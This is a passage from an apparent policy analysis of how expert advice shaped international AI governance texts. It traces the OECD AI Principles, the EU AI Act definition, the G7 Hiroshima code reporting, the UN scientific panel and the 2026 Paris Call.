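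Critics say that the sessions mainly benefit the hosts. A foreign minister or president who chairs one gets attention whether or not anything follows. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called Britain's 2023 session one of the "signature events" of its month in the presidency, and the United Nations used the same term for the American session in 2024. South Korea's 2025 session was also a signature event, and the country's president chaired it.

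Turnover on the Council then makes follow-up harder. The next month's president has a different signature event, and elected members who take an interest soon leave. Switzerland's term ended in December 2024, and Slovenia's and South Korea's ended a year later. These three had done the most of any elected members to keep AI on the agenda, and all had left the Council by the time Altman and Amodei spoke.

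The companies also had interests of their own. LeCun, who worked for Meta, asked for rules that would not hinder open-source models. By his count, Meta's open models had been downloaded 650 million times. Delangue, whose company hosts open-source AI, recommended more of it. Common testing standards would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic if smaller rivals could less easily afford to meet them. None of this makes the requests wrong, and some of the advice went against the speaker's interest. Clark, for instance, warned in 2023 that companies' superior knowledge could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Still, a government has reason to check such advice with someone who does not sell AI, and the Council has no regular way to do that.

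This is the first of five gaps identified in *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a September 2026 report by New York University's Center on International Cooperation that is also titled *Aware but Unwired*. The second is that the Council does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries. At a meeting on Sudan, an expert who explained how armies were using AI there might be more useful than one who described the technology in general, because members could apply the information to a decision they already had to make.

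The third gap is that the Council's existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI. The fourth is that members have not worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace, which the Council has to identify under Article 39 of the UN Charter before it can impose binding measures. A briefer can describe how an AI agent broke into a company's computers, but the permanent members would have to make the legal and political judgement of whether this threatens international peace.

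The fifth gap is the Council's slowness to use AI in its own work, for example to monitor sanctions or warn of approaching conflicts. The Center on International Cooperation expects such uses to be less contested than rules on military AI, and the Council held an informal dialogue on them on 2 September 2026. Progress is therefore most likely in an area that the briefers hardly addressed three weeks later. They came to warn about loss of control and misuse, on which the Council was least able to agree.

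The New York University report recommends recurring briefings and better use of the Council's existing tools. It concludes that in most cases the Council has the tools to deal with AI but lacks the political will to adapt them. The history of the sessions supports this. Zeng suggested a working group in 2023 to give members regular scientific advice, Slovenia asked for regular briefings in 2025, and a year later the lack of structured expertise was still the first gap listed. The General Assembly's scientific panel could now supply some of that advice, but the Council has no systematic way to use it.

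## Expert groups that draft texts at the OECD, the G7 and the UN

In 2018, Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, joined an OECD expert group that met four times in five months. Three months after its last meeting, 42 countries adopted AI principles that drew on the group's work. Clark also spoke to the UN Security Council for a few minutes in July 2023, but the Council has still not adopted a decision on AI.

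Members of an expert group can draft the wording that governments then negotiate. But governments usually appoint their own officials to such groups, so a phrase that remains in the final text did not necessarily come from someone outside government.

### How the OECD wrote its AI Principles

OECD governments decided to produce a text on AI before they asked experts what it should say. In May 2018 the committee of national delegates responsible for digital policy agreed to form an expert group, with the aim of drafting a Recommendation in 2019, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A Recommendation is not legally binding, but it carries a political commitment. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD (TUAC), described the Recommendation as already planned when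 the group first met that September.

The OECD lists 55 members of its expert group, 33 of whom came through national delegations or the European Commission. Most of the 33 were officials, but a few were academics, including two Japanese professors. The other 22 included employees of Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind, trade unionists, privacy campaigners and university researchers. The chair, Wonki Min, was a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee that would turn the group's work into a draft. The group was therefore partly a way for governments to start negotiating early, with outsiders present.

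After the last meeting, in Dubai in February 2019, the committee wrote a draft Recommendation from the group's final document and approved it on 14–15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had two people in the group, which gave it a reason to emphasize the experts' role, but its *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) describes the OECD as reviewing and developing the experts' proposals and does not credit them with the final text.

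The adopted text contains ten principles, five for everyone involved in AI and five for governments. The first five concern inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) lists five priorities that match these almost exactly, and presents them as building on the group's work. But the book came out in June, after ministers had adopted the text, so it may describe the experts' ideas in the governments' words.

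The definitions are easier to trace. *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, the group's own report, which the OECD published that November, sets out the members' common understanding of what an AI system is and of the stages in its life. Governments adopted the four stages, from design to operation and monitoring, but shortened the definition of an AI system. They cut the sentence in which the experts described how such a system works: it perceives its environment, builds a model of it and uses the model to infer what to do. They kept the sentences before and after it.

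The adopted principles also contain many escape clauses. They use "appropriate" seven times to qualify what a company or government should do, as in safeguards "appropriate to the context". Comparing them with the group's last working draft would show whether officials added these qualifications or the experts had already included them to make the text acceptable. The published report is less useful for this comparison because the OECD issued it after the principles were adopted.

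In June 2019, about a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. The G20 includes China, Russia and India. Ministers added a link between human-centred AI and the protection of personal data, according to Informa Connect (2019). Japan, which chaired the G20 that year, had been proposing international principles for AI since it chaired the G7 in 2016. The experts made this aim much easier to achieve by giving Japan a text that other countries had already accepted.

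### A definition that became law

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a longer career than any of the principles. The table compares four versions.

| Element | Expert group, 2019 | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| How it works | Perceives, builds models, infers options | Not described | Infers from its input how to produce outputs | Infers from its input how to produce outputs |
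| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| Environment | Real or virtual | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | Systems may adapt |

The 2023 revision fixed technical problems that ChatGPT had made obvious. A chatbot learns many of its objectives from human writing and from people's ratings of its answers, so the phrase "human-defined objectives" no longer described it well. The revision also restored the idea of inference, which governments had cut from the experts' version four years earlier. Stuart Russell, who had addressed the autonomous weapons talks in 2015, helped write the OECD's public explanation of the changes. So did Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian researcher who had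 co-led the 2018 subgroup on the definition.

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has a definition in Article 3(1) that, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, differs from the OECD's mainly in the order of the clauses. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, which is part of the Act, says legislators wanted the definition to match the work of international organisations closely, partly for legal certainty, so the source does not have to be inferred from the similar wording.

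Wording also passed from the EU to the OECD. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act borrowed "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's definition, but it already listed "content" among the outputs, two and a half years before the OECD did. The OECD openly sought to align its definition with rules then under negotiation in the EU and Japan. It revised the definition separately from the rest of the Recommendation because the matter was urgent, and its governing council approved the change on 8 November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act. Experts, OECD staff and European officials were in effect working on one definition together.

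This is the best-documented case in AI policy of an expert group's work becoming binding law. The definition determines which software the Act covers, and a company whose software falls within it may have to document its data, arrange human oversight or withdraw a banned product. But European legislators chose the duties and penalties themselves, and they had been working on the Act for two and a half years before the revision. Without the expert group, the EU would almost certainly still have an AI law, though it would cover a somewhat different range of software.

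### What governments did with the principles

The OECD (2024) reviewed the Recommendation five years after its adoption and concluded that governments were implementing it. By then 46 countries had joined, and 41 of them had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries anywhere had one in 2017. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 850 of those initiatives came from the EU and the countries that had joined the Recommendation.

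That is about 18 initiatives for each participant and 7 for each of the others. The difference is weak evidence that the principles had an effect, because the countries that joined are mostly rich and already had more to spend on AI. Governments also report their own initiatives, and the OECD was judging the success of its own text. AI strategies would probably have become more common after 2017 anyway, because the technology was improving so fast.

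The review's specific examples are more convincing. Israel and the United Kingdom wrote national principles that reflect the OECD's. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Turkey drew on the OECD principles for their strategies, and the Council of Europe used the revised definition in its treaty on AI and human rights. These are effects on wording, including that of a treaty that legally binds the states that ratify it.

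There is less evidence of changed conduct. Governments told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such general principles into practical measures. Under the principles, governments should ensure a fair transition for workers displaced by AI, but the review found few initiatives to monitor AI's effects on jobs or help workers through the change. Some of the findings also rely on a questionnaire that received few answers. When asked to choose from a list, 17 respondents selected the main opportunities of advanced AI and only seven selected the main risks.

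A stronger test would be whether any government dropped a plan because of the principles, such as a police force abandoning software whose decisions it could not explain. The review has no clear case of this kind. It mostly lists programmes that fit the principles, but almost any AI policy will fit principles that favour investment, skills and safety.

### The G7 code and the companies' reports

The G7 relied more on officials, and outsiders had a much smaller role than at the OECD in 2018. G7 leaders started a process on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and that October they published a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced systems. Officials from the G7 governments negotiated the code. The OECD surveyed members' views to support them, and the European Commission spent about a week collecting outside comments on the draft principles.

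Companies also influenced the content of the G7 code through earlier promises. In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to label AI-generated content. All three commitments reappeared in the G7 code, so governments were largely asking the leading firms to do what those firms had already promised.

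The G7's Hiroshima AI code of conduct had no monitoring system at first. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to design one, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which the British government published. Leading AI companies, academics and campaigners contributed to the design. The OECD tested the system with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it on 7 February 2025, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* (2025).

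Participating organisations answer a questionnaire about their practices, such as how they identify risks, secure their models and label the models' output. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under its name. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD says that it does not amount to compliance with any other rules. The OECD also does not certify the organisations it lists. In terms of the cheap-talk model, the reports are better evidence than a speech because they are detailed and permanent, so a journalist or a former employee can contradict them. But they are weaker than evidence that an outside laboratory has checked.

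The first round produced 19 reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025), about as many as the pilot had participants. The organizations that submitted them included advisory firms and educational institutions as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD press release reprinted by EACCNY.

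According to the press release, many organisations are developing increasingly sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risks. This may well be true, but a single round of reports cannot show that practice changed, let alone that the G7 caused the change. Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, a month before the G7 code existed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. All three companies were reporting earlier decisions when they described these policies to the OECD.

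The best evidence of an effect concerns how companies organise themselves. Participants told the OECD that preparing a report had internal benefits, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in an assessment for the Brookings Institution, also found the documentation valuable inside and outside the companies. This is plausible because a firm that has to explain its testing may discover that two departments do it differently. The result is modest, though, and comes mainly from companies that chose to take part, which probably had better practices to begin with.

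Stronger evidence could come soon. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework on 2 June 2026 and invited organisations to update their reports every year. It will include the reports that arrived by 1 September in its next review. Researchers will then be able to compare a company's reports from successive years and, more usefully, check whether firms that report have improved faster than similar firms that do not.

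### What governments kept from the UN advisory body

The UN's advisory body published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. Three days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The table compares the body's seven recommendations with the Compact.

| Recommendation of the advisory body | What the Compact did |
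|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | Agreed to create it |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year | Agreed to start one, without fixing how often |
| Exchange for AI standards | Asked standards bodies to cooperate |
| Network for training and expertise | Promised partnerships in general terms |
| Global fund for AI | Asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing |
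| Global framework for AI data | Requested a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Requested a proposal for an office covering all digital technology |

Governments accepted two recommendations almost as the experts wrote them and weakened the other five. The two they accepted provide information and discussion. Of the other five, the fund would have cost money, and the data framework could have limited how countries and companies use a valuable resource. The threshold rule predicts this pattern.

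The final report came out three days before the Compact was adopted, too late to shape it. The first draft of the Compact, from April 2024, already included a scientific panel and a dialogue. The advisory body could have influenced that draft through its interim report, which had argued for regular scientific assessment of AI, and through its contacts with diplomats. Its final report then supported proposals that had already been made.

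The idea of a panel was also older than the body. Canada and France announced an international panel on AI in December 2018, then turned it into the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller research initiative that began in 2020. The experts of 2023 probably helped a stalled proposal by arguing that the panel should belong to the UN, where every country would have a voice, but they did not have to persuade Canada or France that a panel was a good idea.

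The advisory body had also limited its own proposals. Its members considered an international agency that could monitor AI and enforce rules, like the one for nuclear energy, but decided not to recommend it for the time being. They may have thought it premature or expected governments to refuse. If experts leave out what governments will reject, a high acceptance rate partly measures how well they predict governments' decisions.

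### The panel and the Geneva meeting

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the panel and the dialogue promised in the Compact. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without recommending any. They also may not cover military uses of AI, the subject on which governments would give up the most by accepting limits. The dialogue will meet in Geneva and New York in turn, according to Fudan University.

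In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had let the resolution pass six months earlier, so its position had hardened, but it could not block the panel in the Assembly.

The panel published its preliminary report just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on human rights and children. It warned that existing safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The panel could not tell governments what to do about this, but at the launch the Secretary-General told them not to wait (UN (2026)) and said that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)).

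The Geneva meeting gave the panel an audience of governments from every region. Officials prepared it through six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the UN (2026). The programme covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. Delegates met to exchange views rather than to negotiate a treaty, so the meeting could at most draw attention to issues, influence the wording of later texts and perhaps shift some positions. It brought in far more people than a Security Council session with four speakers, but with so many submissions, the organisers could find support for nearly any summary they wanted to write.

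No government is known to have changed a policy because of the panel's report, but five months is too short a time to conclude much from that. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which many supporters of the AI panel take as their model, published its first report in 1990, two years before governments signed the climate convention. Government approval may also matter. Governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, which is slow and can blunt the findings, but makes it awkward for a government to dispute them afterwards. The AI panel's members write in a personal capacity, so governments can ignore their findings without contradicting themselves.

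Rivalry between the US and China is the more immediate obstacle. In July 2026, Brookings published a background paper titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and that summer included the Geneva meeting. The two governments can use a shared scientific assessment to settle some factual disputes, but not the question of which of them should lead.

### Summits, the Paris Call and the appeal of November 2026

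Since 2023 governments have also held a series of AI summits outside the UN, which clearly led them to commission experts. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, they agreed on a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio. It is much harder to find a government decision that the report caused. The first full edition came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit it was meant for, and the United States and the United Kingdom then refused to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said that the declaration was too vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security, so its refusal was not a rejection of the experts' warnings.

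Two texts from November 2026 come closer to what the experts had asked for. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

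The promise to share alerts resembles the requests that Altman and Bengio had made to the Security Council in September. But France had chosen the speakers for that session and then sponsored the Call, so the French government's own plans could explain the resemblance. Two of the companies whose heads had testified also signed the Call. Their signatures make the testimony slightly more credible, since each company accepted in writing some of what it had asked of others, but they don't add much because the Call contains no commitment that a company could break.

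On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The timetable is very ambitious, since the UN took 22 months to get from the Compact's promise of a scientific panel to the panel's first report, and that panel has no power over anyone. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

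The main difficulty is American policy. Two months before the appeal, the United States repeated its opposition to global governance of AI, and independent oversight is the part of the proposal it would find hardest to accept. Guterres can convene governments and lend the experts his office's authority, but he cannot offer the United States anything in return for agreeing.

The Center on International Cooperation had described AI governance that autumn as developing at three scales at once: groups of like-minded states, the US–China deal on incidents, and the UN's universal bodies, where the other efforts might eventually come together. The Paris Call is an example of the first and the Secretary-General's appeal of the last. For now, the smaller groups agree on more but leave out more of the states whose conduct matters.

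### Do experts succeed only because the texts are cheap?

A sceptic can explain most of this record without giving the experts much credit. Governments lose little by endorsing principles they can interpret as they like, so they will sign almost anything reasonable. In the threshold rule, C is so low that testimony hardly has to change p.

The sceptic is largely right about why governments accepted these texts. The UN's treatment of its advisory body is good evidence, because the same experts made seven proposals to the same governments at the same time, and the proposals that required the least of them did best. The United States has also turned against shared governance since 2019, as AI became more valuable, which supports the same view.

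However, the ease of adopting a text does not explain why governments chose particular wording. The EU first defined AI using a list of programming techniques in an annex. It could have kept that definition, but it chose the OECD's approach because that was available, technically sound and already familiar to the EU's trading partners. When governments want a text but do not care strongly about its details, people who can supply a good one have influence. Hall and Deardorff describe experts as helping officials who already agree with them, which fits this case better than any theory of persuasion.

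Nonbinding texts can also influence binding law later. In 1980 the OECD adopted nonbinding privacy guidelines drafted by an expert group under the Australian judge Michael Kirby. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites them in its preamble, and its rules for government agencies follow them closely, so their effect on Australian law is well established. But the law took eight years, and Kirby had also led the Australian inquiry that recommended it. The guidelines mattered where someone in the country was ready to use them. The United States endorsed them too, but it still has no general federal privacy law for companies.

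Experts have also recently drafted a text with higher stakes. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to manage serious risks, and the European Commission asked independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of a code of practice that explains how. They finished it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the law. Meta's public refusal suggests that signing would have constrained the company. But the experts could ask for this much only because legislators had already voted for the duties that the code describes.
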